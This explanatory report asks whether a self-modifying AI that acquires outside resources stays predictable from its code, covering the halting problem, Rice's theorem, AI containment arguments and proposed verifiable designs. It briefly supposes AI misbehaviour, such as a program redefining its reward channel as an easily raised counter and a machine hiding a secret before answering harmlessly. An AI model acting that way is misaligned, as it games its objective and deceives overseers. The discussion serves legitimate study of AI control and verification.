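# Whether a self-modifying AI stays predictable once it acquires outside resources and new physical capabilities

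## The question and the terms it needs

Self-modifying AI is software that can change its own program or write the program that replaces it. Researchers in the theory of computation and in AI safety have long asked how predictable such software is. Given the full text of a program before it runs, how much can anyone predict about what it will do after it has changed itself and gained computers, tools and equipment it lacked at the start?

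Suppose a grower writes a program to run a greenhouse cheaply. On the first day it runs on one laptop. Once a minute it reads a thermometer, switches the heater on if the reading is below 18 degrees, switches it off if the reading is above 20, and adds a line to a log. Anyone who has the code and the thermometer readings can trace every step by hand. The program also contains a routine that searches for cheaper ways of working and adopts them, and the routine can spend money from a bank account. Two years later the program runs on forty rented servers. The routine has replaced nearly all of the original code several times over, and the program has had a workshop build a heat store that works by a physical effect the grower had never heard of. The file from the first day is still on the laptop, unaltered. Could someone who read that file carefully on the first day have reached any reliable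 conclusion about how the program would behave two years later?

### Code, extensions and machines

Source code here means the full description of a program before it runs. For the greenhouse program, that is a few pages of instructions. For a neural network, the kind of system behind today's AI models, it is the weights (the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them) and the program that runs them. Weights are far harder for people to read than instructions, but they are just as definite. An agent built on such a model also has a harness, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and instructions.

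In this report, self-modification means that a program changes its own code or weights, or builds the program that replaces it. The changed version, or the new agent, is its successor. The term covers all three levels of change that Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, although he uses "self-modification" only for the shallowest. At that level, a program changes its code but keeps the same underlying algorithm, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. The second level is self-improvement, which usually runs into diminishing returns. For example, a program that speeds up other programs might gain 20 per cent when first applied to its own code, 3 per cent on the second pass, and nothing after a few more. The third is recursive self-improvement, in which each version is better than the last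 at producing the next, and a wholly different algorithm may replace the original more than once.

An extension is anything the agent adds to what it started with, such as storage, computing power, information, tools, other machines or physical abilities. A program can extend itself without modifying itself, for example by renting a server while leaving its own code unchanged. Yampolskiy does not count purchases of this sort as recursive improvement; for that, he writes, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory instead of buying more of the type it already has. These purchases still matter for prediction because of a difference between two mathematical models of a computer.

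A finite-state machine has a fixed number of possible configurations and a rule for moving from one to the next. The greenhouse heater with its controller has two, on and off. It turns on when the reading is below 18, turns off when it is above 20, and otherwise stays as it was. A laptop with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite-state machine, but a much larger one. A memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible configurations, so ten bits give 1,024, and eight gigabytes give a number about 19 billion digits long. In this report, a fixed machine is a computer whose memory, speed and connections do not change while the program runs.

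The Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, has a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. For example, a machine that adds one to a binary number starts at the rightmost digit and moves left, changing each 1 to 0, until it reaches a 0 or an empty cell, where it writes 1 and stops. It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve). The same rules work for a number of any length because there is always another cell. With unlimited room, some classes of question become undecidable, which means that no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. A program that can always rent more storage fits neither model exactly, because its memory is finite at any moment but has no fixed limit.

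### Proofs and invariants

A proof is a chain of steps from stated assumptions, and a reader or a machine can check each step. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2*a* and 2*b* for whole numbers *a* and *b*, so their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), which is even. This proves the result for infinitely many pairs, which testing could not do because it covers only the cases somebody tried.

Much of the attraction of proof for programs that rewrite themselves is that if each rewrite carried a separate chance of going wrong, a long enough series would almost surely contain a failure. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gives this as the reason for wanting something like proof, though it does not hope for absolute safety. But Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that beyond a moderate level of complexity, the analysis of prediction algorithms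 runs into Gödel incompleteness, the fact that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. He took the limit to apply to intelligent systems generally.

The most important kind of proof for a changing program concerns an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every permitted step keeps true. For example, a chess bishop moves only along diagonals, and all the squares on a diagonal are the same colour. We therefore know, without predicting any moves, that a bishop that starts on a light square will stay on light squares, whoever is playing and however well.

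Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applied the idea to self-improving programs. He used "Friendliness" for the quality that would make a powerful AI good for people. *Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky, 2005), a message to the SL4 mailing list, defines it as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". *Re: A conversation on Friendliness* (Metaqualia, 2004) quotes at length an earlier exchange in which he described how this would work. Deduction alone, without probability, would establish that the program obeys the invariant, and the invariant would require any new version the program builds to provably obey it too. Building a successor would then be one of the program's permitted steps, as a bishop's move is in chess.

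An invariant guarantees only what its wording covers. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program with the provable invariant that it maximises its "reward channel", by which the designers mean a big green button attached to the machine. The program might change the term to refer to an internal counter that is easy to increase. Its behaviour would still satisfy the theorem, but the proof would be of no use to the designers.

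### What to predict, and from what

"Predicting the program" can mean at least three different things, and the bishop has already separated two of them. The most demanding is to predict exact actions: in the greenhouse, the minute at which the heater will next come on. Hibbard, in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, gives the idea a precise form for an agent whose actions are a sequence of zeros and ones, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on. A predictor *p* (a predictor may be a person or a program; here it is a program) learns to predict the sequence if there is some number *r* such that, for every *n* greater than *r*,

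*p*(*x*₁ *x*₂ … *x*ₙ) = *x*ₙ₊₁.

The predictor may make mistakes early on. After some point it must get every single action right, for ever.

A property of behaviour is a statement about everything the agent will do, such as "it never sends data out" or "it never switches the heater on when the reading is above 20". In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat safety in these terms. They specify a target set of acceptable outcomes, which might be as broad as "humanity survives" or as narrow as "the system does not lie to its operators". A prediction algorithm, as they define it, is any method for telling whether a system's outcomes fall inside that set. They add that forecasting every output is unnecessary and would defeat the purpose of having the system. Some statements covered by their target sets concern only the system's outputs, such as whether the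 greenhouse program ever issues a certain command. Others also depend on the outside world, such as whether the seedlings survive the winter, which is partly determined by the weather.

An agent's aims are what it is working towards, by whatever route. Someone who knows that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is working towards a win can say a lot about how the game will probably end but very little about the next move. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the suggestion that knowing an agent's aims could replace predicting its behaviour. Their reasons depend on where that knowledge would come from.

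Predictions of all these kinds can rest on different foundations, one of which is the code alone. A reader can show from the greenhouse program's first-day text that the instructions for a reading above 20 never include switching the heater on. Strictly, this is a result about an abstract program. Applied to a laptop on a bench, it also relies on the laptop executing the code correctly, and so on a world-model, meaning the assumptions about hardware, surroundings and physical law on which a proof or a plan depends. The assurance Yudkowsky had in mind depended on the starting code, the starting data and chips that behave as their designer specified. He also wanted the calculation to include the possibility of hardware error, and pointed to Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems*, which gives a theoretical design that combines unreliable atomic parts into a logic unit with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴.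 The claim that the greenhouse never falls below 15 degrees needs a much larger world-model, covering the heater's power, the heat lost through the glass, the thermometer's accuracy and the coldest night the place will see.

The remaining basis for prediction is observed behaviour. A predictor that fits Hibbard's definition receives only the sequence so far, not the code. The grower's neighbour, who has watched the greenhouse lights for two winters, is in much the same position. People ordinarily predict one another from behaviour too.

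Where knowledge of aims belongs among these bases depends on what an aim is, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out three accounts. On the first, an aim is a summary of what the system tends to do, so rabbits desire carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. Using such an aim to predict behaviour is circular, because the aim is itself based on behaviour. On the second, training instils the aim, which may differ from the one the trainers intended. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a labyrinth might start painting the floor once it has access to red paint. On the third, engineers write the aim directly into the system. They grant that knowing an aim of this kind would solve the problem of prediction, but regard it as a technological fantasy for systems built by training.

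### The argument from self-extension

With these terms in place, the case against predicting the greenhouse program from its first-day file takes four premises.

1. On a fixed machine, a program's code, its starting state and its inputs settle everything it does.
2. An agent that extends itself is no longer that system.
3. Nobody knows in advance a limit on the extensions it will make.
4. Prediction from code needs such a limit.

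Therefore prediction from code fails for an agent that extends itself.

The first premise is a large concession to the other side, because it means that a computer program is as orderly as any mechanism and that two copies that start alike and receive the same inputs will stay alike. (A program that uses random numbers fits the premise if the random draws count as inputs.) "Settle" is the right verb, since the premise does not imply that anyone has time to work out the answer. The premise also has to mention inputs. *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here* (Powell, 2009), another message to the SL4 list, describes a method for analysing a finite computer completely, and the method begins by forbidding input and output to anything except memory.

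Someone who defends the second premise can admit that the first-day file set everything in motion. They can still argue that the reader of the file made a calculation about a particular system, a laptop with a certain amount of memory, a certain number of connections and a heater attached by cable, and that two years later no such system is running the greenhouse. Self-modification makes the difference between the two systems larger. Yampolskiy remarks that when most of an agent's code has been replaced, it becomes unclear what "self" refers to, and he suggests describing such a system as one that tries to create a different system better at achieving the same goals. If that is the right description, the first-day file is the code of an earlier system that led to the current one.

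Under the third premise, no limit is known, though one may well exist. Yampolskiy leaves open whether some upper bound restricts any self-improving program to a finite number of significant rewrites. But the grower could not have listed the heat store as a possible extension, because she did not know the effect it uses. The designers of a more capable agent would likewise be unable to list extensions that use physics the agent has discovered and they have not.

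As for the fourth premise, a reader has to know what there is to trace before tracing a program, and what counts as a step before proving something about all its possible steps. A reader whose world-model omits the heat store can't conclude anything about what the program does with it. Yudkowsky said something similar in the 2004 exchange, though he was not defending the argument. He said that mathematical proof can maintain an invariant only about the parts of reality that one controls almost deterministically, "such as your own transistors". The effects of action outside those parts remain uncertain, and an agent that keeps extending itself does more and more of its work there.

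On a broad reading, the conclusion rules out predicting the AI's actions, properties or aims, whether from its code alone or from its code and a world-model. On a narrower reading, it rules out only predicting exact actions, and the kind of knowledge in the bishop example is still possible. Neither reading affects the neighbour who watches the lights, because she never relied on the code.

In 2006, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued with Yudkowsky over a question of this kind. According to Hibbard, Legg claimed that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky answered that he was trying to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly.

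## Predicting a program confined to one machine

By the first premise, a copy of the greenhouse program that receives the same thermometer readings will do whatever the original does. So one way to predict the original is to run a copy on a faster laptop. If somebody can supply the readings in advance, the copy's log will show the exact minute at which the heater will next come on.

Running a copy of a program can answer questions about what it will do over a fixed period. It helps much less with a claim such as "the program never sends data out", because a copy that has sent nothing for a year may still send something tomorrow. To establish that claim, a predictor has to work out from the code what the program will do over its entire run. Turing proved in 1936 that no single method of doing this works for every program.

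### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose a program H takes the text of any program P and any input, and always reports correctly whether P eventually stops on that input. Anyone could then write another program, D, that takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. If H reports that P stops, D loops forever; otherwise, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore loops forever if H reports that it stops, and stops if H reports that it doesn't. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

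The proof shows that every candidate for H fails on some program, but that program may be easy to predict by other means. For example, a crude candidate might run P for a million steps, answer "stops" if P has stopped by then, and otherwise answer "never stops". The D built from this candidate spends more than a million steps waiting for its answer, receives "never stops", and then stops. The candidate is wrong about this D, but a person who knows how D is built can correctly predict that it stops.

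Other programs are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to self-reference. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) describes a program of fewer than two dozen lines that searches for positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, such that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ, and stops if it finds any. Pierre de Fermat asserted in 1637 that no such numbers exist, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. Until then, nobody could have proved that the program runs for ever.

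In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about whether a program stops to almost everything else about what programs compute. Every program computes a function, which gives an output for each input on which the program stops and nothing for the others. A property of such functions is trivial if all computable functions have it or none do. Rice's theorem, as Fox (2024) states it in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, is that a property of these functions is decidable if and only if it is trivial. So if some computable functions have a property and others do not, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program, given its text, whether its function has that property.

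The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution to the halting problem. We assume that the function of a program that never stops on any input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) We then choose a program G whose function has the property. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, we write a new program that first runs T on I and then runs G on the new program's own input. If T stops, the new program computes the same function as G, so it has the property. If T never stops, the new program never reaches G, so it computes nothing and lacks the property. A checker that could always distinguish these cases could therefore determine whether T stops on I.

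Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, not how it computes it. Anyone can determine whether a Turing machine has at most 100 states by counting them, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The theorem also applies directly to agents like the greenhouse program, which keep reading and acting without ever returning a final answer, if the task and any random draws are treated as the input and the history of the interaction as the output, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) does.

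The theorem rules out a verifier that works for any program whatever, but a guarantee about one program can still be total, such as the guarantee that the first-day greenhouse code never switches the heater on above 20 degrees. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for teaching ethics alongside the theory of computation, concludes from the theorem that automated verification of "aligned" behaviour can never give total guarantees, which is correct only for a verifier that has to handle every program.

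### What finite memory changes

Both theorems assume an unlimited tape. A laptop has at most 2ⁿ configurations, where *n* is the number of bits on it that can change, including those on the disk and in the processor's registers and caches. If the laptop receives no input, each configuration leads to exactly one next configuration. A program that runs for more than 2ⁿ steps must therefore repeat a configuration, and from then on it loops forever.

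A machine with three bits of memory can hold a number from 0 to 7. One such machine squares the number at each step, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 8. Starting from 0, it goes to 1, then 2, then 5, and then back to 2, because 5² + 1 is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2. After that it alternates between 2 and 5, so four steps of arithmetic are enough to show that it never stops and never holds a 7.

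The same method works for any *n*. The predictor runs a copy of the program and counts its steps. If the copy has not stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it never will. The method Powell described on the SL4 list excluded outside input. When the program reads a thermometer, its exact actions depend on the readings, but the predictor can still check properties of its behaviour without knowing them. Each configuration now has one possible successor for each reading, and together the configurations form a finite network. A finite search of this network will either find a path to a configuration in which the program sends data out or show that none exists.

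The first premise is therefore true on a fixed machine, and so is the stronger claim that a general procedure can work out what the code determines, provided the question concerns the machine's own configurations and outputs. Halting is decidable on such a machine, and so are the properties that Rice's theorem shows to be undecidable on a machine with unlimited tape.

Even for a small memory, the search is too large to finish. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which gives 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible configurations. A computer that had checked a billion configurations a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10²⁷. A program can reach the full bound, because one that counts upwards in that kilobyte passes through every configuration before it repeats one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that real computers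 are always decidable in theory, but argue that the useful limit is about 2⁸⁰ steps, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states of a single megabit.

Some methods are better than exhaustive search, but every known general method takes a number of steps that, in the worst cases, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Determining whether a program with a given amount of memory ever reaches a certain configuration is PSPACE-complete. This means that a computer can solve the problem using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and that every other problem solvable within such a limit can be translated into this one. Most computer scientists doubt that any method is fast in every case, though nobody has proved that none is.

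*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects similar results that bear on AI. Checking a finite-state system against statements about the order of events, such as "the vent never opens while the heater is on", is PSPACE-complete when the statements are written in linear temporal logic, a standard notation. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network, in which each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The corresponding problem for one idealised type of transformer, the architecture behind language models, is EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder still. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that restricted systems may be easier to verify.

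The greenhouse controller is much easier to analyse than the worst case. To prove that the heater never comes on above 20 degrees, a reader finds the few instructions that can switch it on and sees that each follows a test of the temperature reading. This argument covers all 10²⁴⁶⁶ configurations without checking them individually, just as the rule that a bishop stays on squares of one colour covers every possible game of chess. It works because the grower wrote the program in a way that people can follow. There is no theoretical guarantee of an equally short proof for code produced by an automated search, or for a billion trained weights, even if the property is true of them.

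### Code that rewrites itself on a fixed machine

This analysis still holds when the greenhouse program's routine adopts cheaper ways of working, as long as the machine stays fixed. A laptop keeps its programs in the same memory as its data, and the processor fetches and carries out instructions one after another by a rule that the manufacturer built into the chip. When the routine replaces the threshold of 18 degrees with 17, or replaces the whole control method, it changes bits that the processor will later read as instructions. Those bits were already among the *n*, so a search through the 2ⁿ configurations covers every version that the program could turn itself into, along with the original.

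Self-modification makes no difference on an unlimited tape either. One can treat the changing program as text that a fixed interpreter reads and alters. The two together form an ordinary program, so Turing's and Rice's theorems still apply. A neural network that adjusts its own weights fits the same description, with the program that runs the weights as the interpreter. If that program changes too, the processor serves as the interpreter. Gumbau Mezquita reaches a similar view formally. He numbers all programs and treats self-modification as a computable rule that maps one number to another. Deciding whether a safety property will survive the next change is then another case of Rice's theorem, and he concludes that the same barrier applies to fixed and changing programs.

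Yampolskiy left open whether there is an upper bound on the number of significant rewrites a self-improving program can make. Confining the program to a fixed machine also settles this question, because *n* bits can hold at most 2ⁿ different texts. The program must eventually stop changing or return to an earlier version.

Self-modification makes proofs harder to find. The argument about the heater relied on finding every instruction that can switch it on, and that list is out of date as soon as the routine writes a new one. A proof for the self-modifying program must also show that the routine never installs a version without the test. If the routine accepts any code that lowers the fuel bill, the statement is probably false. If it accepts only code that passes a check for the test, the proof may be only a little longer than before.

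### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The best-known attempt to draw a practical conclusion from these theorems is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). They consider a superintelligent machine with a program R, which takes the state of the world D as input and acts on the world according to its output. Containing the machine requires a procedure that decides, for any R and D, whether running R on D will harm people. They call this the harming problem and use the construction that proves Rice's theorem to show that it is undecidable. Given any Turing machine T and input I, one can write a program that runs T on I and then does something harmful. Since running T cannot itself affect anyone, the program does harm exactly when T halts on I. A procedure that solved the harming problem would therefore also solve the halting problem.

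That theorem applies to all programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives as input, and that R can perform at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem. They know that engineers verify restricted classes of program, such as those for train scheduling, but think this approach cannot work for a superintelligence. In their view, a machine that is to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change will need a programming language without such restrictions and the whole state of the world as its input.

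Fox objects to a different step, in which Alfonseca and colleagues describe Rice's theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. That description is too broad, as the example of counting states shows. Fox suspects that intelligence and containment both depend partly on how a machine works. If ChatGPT took a year over each reply, people might hesitate to call it intelligent however good the replies were. A machine might also write a secret on its tape and erase it before giving a harmless answer, but an observer of the tape would still have seen the secret. Rice's theorem does not apply directly to properties of this kind. The objection does little to weaken the main result, because the proof about harm uses the halting problem directly. Fox also accepts that containment is undecidable if it is defined by outputs alone. He expects it to be undecidable on his own definition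 too, though he has no proof.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published the most direct reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Its argument depends on the difference between arbitrary programs and particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers routinely reason about what a specific piece of software will do, and have formally verified an operating system. CSER also responds to the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, arguing that designers could in principle build it not to. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, and we do not usually regard people as unpredictable in principle for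 that reason.

Studying one particular program is not enough if that program is a universal machine, because whether it halts is a separate question for every input, and no procedure answers all of them. Limiting the programs that the machine will run does help. CSER's reply shows that the theorem allows designers to do this, but not that they will, or that a system restricted in this way would be as useful. People now widely use AI models to write and run new programs, and an agent that may run anything it writes closely resembles the machine that Alfonseca and colleagues assume. CSER grants that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and that their unintended consequences could be a great source of risk.

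The impossibility result also depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. Their control strategy must stop R whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise. If we drop the second requirement, we can use a computable gate that runs a program only after finding a proof that it is harmless and refuses everything else. If the assumptions behind its proofs are true, the gate will never let a harmful program through. It will refuse some harmless ones, and by the theorem no improvement to the gate can eliminate all such refusals. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the best we can hope for is an error rate that is small but above zero. This gate's errors would all be refusals of harmless programs. How much useful work would get past it is an open question that computability theory does not answer.

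The busy beaver problem gives some idea of how far work on particular programs can go. The problem is to find the most steps that a Turing machine with a given number of states can take, starting from a blank tape, and still stop. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used it to illustrate the difficulty of containment, because all attempts to prove that about 40 five-state machines run for ever had failed. Those cases now have proofs. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) report that they settled all 181,385,789 machines they had to consider, with a computer-checked proof for each, and that the longest run that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

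No universal method exists, so they wrote many specialised programs, known as deciders. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes a decider as a program that answers HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Most of the deciders in the final proof look for an invariant, a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains none in which the machine stops, and can never be left once entered. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen runs for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop, and the proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

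Both sides of the dispute can draw on this result. It supports CSER's point that a particular case can be solved even when no general procedure exists. But these are tiny programs that hundreds of people discussed over two years, and adding a single state brings back machines that the collaboration believes are mathematically hard. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, one machine with 748 states runs for ever, but no proof from those axioms can show that it does.

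The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues does not apply to a program confined to one laptop. It assumes that the program can imitate any Turing machine, with as much tape as that machine needs. A program limited to *n* bits of memory can imitate only the machines that fit, so whether it ever issues a given command is decidable, even if the general method is slow. Predicting whether the command would harm anyone requires a model of the world as well as the code.

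### Building from parts that halt

Melo and colleagues use the distinction between arbitrary and particular programs to guide design. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They define an aligned AI as one whose outputs always satisfy a "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. They propose starting from a finite set of components and operations that provably have the desired property and building only with those. If the operations preserve the property, every system built this way has it too, and the number of possible systems is unlimited.

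Their main example is a neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer takes a fixed amount of computation, so the network always halts. An input *L* bits long has 2ᴸ possible values, and one could in principle run the network on each and have the judge check every output. Since that would take far too long for any realistic *L*, they suggest running the judge alongside the network. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes one that the judge is known to accept.

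An agent built on such a network is not guaranteed to halt. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it produces an end marker, which it may never do, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of pieces. This ensures that each call to the model ends, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may still loop forever. Melo and colleagues guarantee halting by adding a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

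The journal version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but halting alone does not resolve the undecidability. For any program T, we can write a second program that accepts a whole number *k*, runs T for *k* steps, and opens the greenhouse vent if T has stopped by then. The second program halts on every input, but deciding whether it opens the vent for any *k* is the halting problem for T. The question becomes decidable only if the number of possible inputs is also finite, as it is in the example with *L* bits. Even then, the number may be enormous. If the greenhouse program reads a thermometer with 256 possible values every minute and stops after one day, there are about 10³⁴⁶⁸ possible sequences of readings.

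The judge that runs alongside the network is the more useful half of the proposal, because it does not require anyone to predict what the network will do. The design ensures that every output leaving the system has passed the judge. For a program that can modify itself, this holds only if the judge sits in memory that the program cannot write to. It also holds only for what the judge can assess. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Gumbau Mezquita also objects, based on Trakhtenbrot's theorem about finite structures, that a method for checking any one finite machine does not give a guarantee for all of them at once.

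Mark Waser, who has written about the design of ethical machines, argues that a system can have unbounded learning or provability, but not both. Gumbau Mezquita similarly writes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate of safety. Waser is right if provability means a general procedure that settles any question about what the system may learn to do, and his claim is then close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. But the claim is false if provability means a proof of some chosen property. Suppose a learning program of any power, with unlimited memory, controls a heater through a switch that cuts the current whenever the temperature reading is above 20 degrees, and the program cannot alter the switch. The heater will never run while the reading is above 20, whatever the program learns.

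Most properties that people care about depend on more than a single switch, so Waser's choice is still a real one for many of them, such as whether the seedlings survive. But it assumes unlimited learning, which no program can do in *n* bits of memory. Once that memory is full, the program can learn something new only by discarding something it has stored, unless it finds more memory.

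## What changes when the program can add storage

Suppose the greenhouse program also has a useless task to do between thermometer readings. It goes through the even numbers in order, starting from 4, and tests whether each is the sum of two primes (numbers above 1 with no divisors except 1 and themselves). For example, 28 passes because 5 + 23 = 28. The program keeps the roof vent shut as long as every number passes. If a number fails, the program opens the vent and never closes it again.

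Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 passes. Nobody has proved it or found an exception since Goldbach proposed it in 1742. Whether someone who reads the code can predict that the vent will stay shut depends on how much storage the program has.

### A 64-bit counter

Programs commonly store a whole number in 64 bits. The largest even number that fits is 2⁶⁴ − 2, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and we can suppose that the program goes back to 4 after testing it. From then on it only repeats earlier tests, so checking about nine quintillion even numbers would show whether the vent ever opens.

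Mathematicians have done roughly a fifth of that check. In *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014) confirmed the conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. According to their project's website, *Goldbach conjecture verification*, the work took the equivalent of about 782 years on a single processor core, including double-checking the first tenth of the range. Near 10¹⁸, one core of an ordinary desktop processor took 48 minutes to check each interval of 10¹² numbers. At about that speed, checking the rest of the 64-bit range would take some 1,400 years on one core, or less than a year and a half on a thousand cores.

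*A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) still gives 4 × 10¹⁸ as the peer-reviewed record. *Empirical Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture Beyond Four Quintillion* (2025), an unreviewed preprint, claims to reach 6 × 10¹⁸, about a third of the 64-bit range. It relies on probabilistic tests, which can occasionally accept a number that is not prime. Gridbach, a grid computing project, also describes its work as updating the record.

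### Storage on demand

Suppose the program can buy more storage whenever it needs it. Large searches of this kind do run out of room. *GoldbachGPU* (2026) describes software for testing the conjecture on a single graphics card. According to the paper, a complete table of primes becomes too big for such a card's memory somewhere beyond 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹, but the software reaches 10¹² on a card with 8 gigabytes by dividing the work into segments.

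A fixed program can use any number of disks, even if its 64-bit addresses cover only 2⁶⁴ locations. It arranges the disks in a row and works on one at a time, so it only needs instructions for moving to the next or previous disk. If there is no next disk, it buys one. The processor and code then serve as a Turing machine's finite list of rules, and the row of disks serves as its tape. A Turing machine has written on only finitely many cells after any finite number of steps, so a tape that grows on demand works as well as an infinite one. This assumes the program can always buy another disk, which may not be true in a finite universe.

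On a fixed machine with *n* bits, a predictor could run a copy of the program for 2ⁿ steps and conclude that if it was still running, it would never stop. The predictor has to know *n* before starting, but *n* has no final value when the program can add storage. A program that counts upwards for ever, adding a bit whenever it needs one, never stops and never repeats a configuration. A predictor who runs a copy will still see it stop if it does, but no longer has a general way to establish that it never will.

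Added storage makes the same difference to a language model. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text, and reads only text of bounded length, is equivalent to a finite-state machine. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected one such model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory it could read from and write to. With a specific set of prompts and no change to the model's weights, the combination exactly simulates a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a model can do this without a separate memory if its chain of thought, the text it produces on the way to an answer, can grow without limit. That text then serves as the storage, organised as a queue.

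An agent with a file system and a budget for more disks resembles Schuurmans's arrangement, so no general procedure can predict its behaviour for all prompts. But universality describes what the system can do with the right prompts, and implies little about its behaviour with ordinary ones. Schuurmans's result is also a successful prediction about a network with 540 billion weights. The simulated machine has at most 30 rules, one for each combination of state and symbol, so the simulation stays correct however long it runs if the model responds correctly in a finite number of cases.

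### Predicting the vent for all time

Even if the Goldbach program keeps adding storage, a reader can run a copy of it to find out whether the vent will be open on a given date. To predict that the vent will never open, the reader has to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

The evidence so far suggests the vent will stay shut. For every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, Oliveira e Silva and his collaborators found the smallest prime that can be added to another prime to give that number. The largest they ever needed was 9,781, so no number they checked came close to lacking such a pair.

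Patterns in the primes can nevertheless hold for a very long way and then break. Mathematicians have a standard estimate, called li, of how many primes there are up to any given number. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page that cites the original papers, reports that the estimate is never below the true count for any number up to 10¹⁹, but that it has been proved to fall below somewhere near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. A greenhouse program that opens the vent the first time this happens would keep it shut forever if it had a 63-bit counter. A 132-byte counter can hold 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, so a program with slightly more storage than that would eventually open the vent, though this would take longer than any greenhouse could last. A complete check of the smaller machine therefore gives the wrong answer for the larger one, even though the rule is the same.

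Undecidability, in the sense used here, applies only to classes of questions, so none of this makes Goldbach's conjecture undecidable. For a single yes-or-no question, either a procedure that always outputs yes or one that always outputs no is correct. Nobody knows which is correct for Goldbach's conjecture, but that can change. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis, open since 1859, working with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and the Lean community confirmed that it is valid.

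### A program whose output is always even

A program can read a whole number in binary and print its double by copying the digits and then writing a 0 at the end, so that 1011 (eleven) becomes 10110 (twenty-two). Everything it prints is even, because a binary number is even exactly when it ends in 0. The proof uses the invariant that, until the program writes the final 0, it has printed a copy of the digits it has read so far. Each step keeps this true whether the number has ten digits or ten billion.

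A program that doubles whole numbers still gives only even outputs when it runs short of memory. If it does its arithmetic in 64 bits and drops any digit that doesn't fit, doubling 2⁶³ gives 0, which is wrong but still even. But if a program triples its input under the same limit, tripling 2⁶³ gives 2⁶³ again, which is not a multiple of 3. Once that program can add storage as needed, the prediction that every output is a multiple of 3 becomes true.

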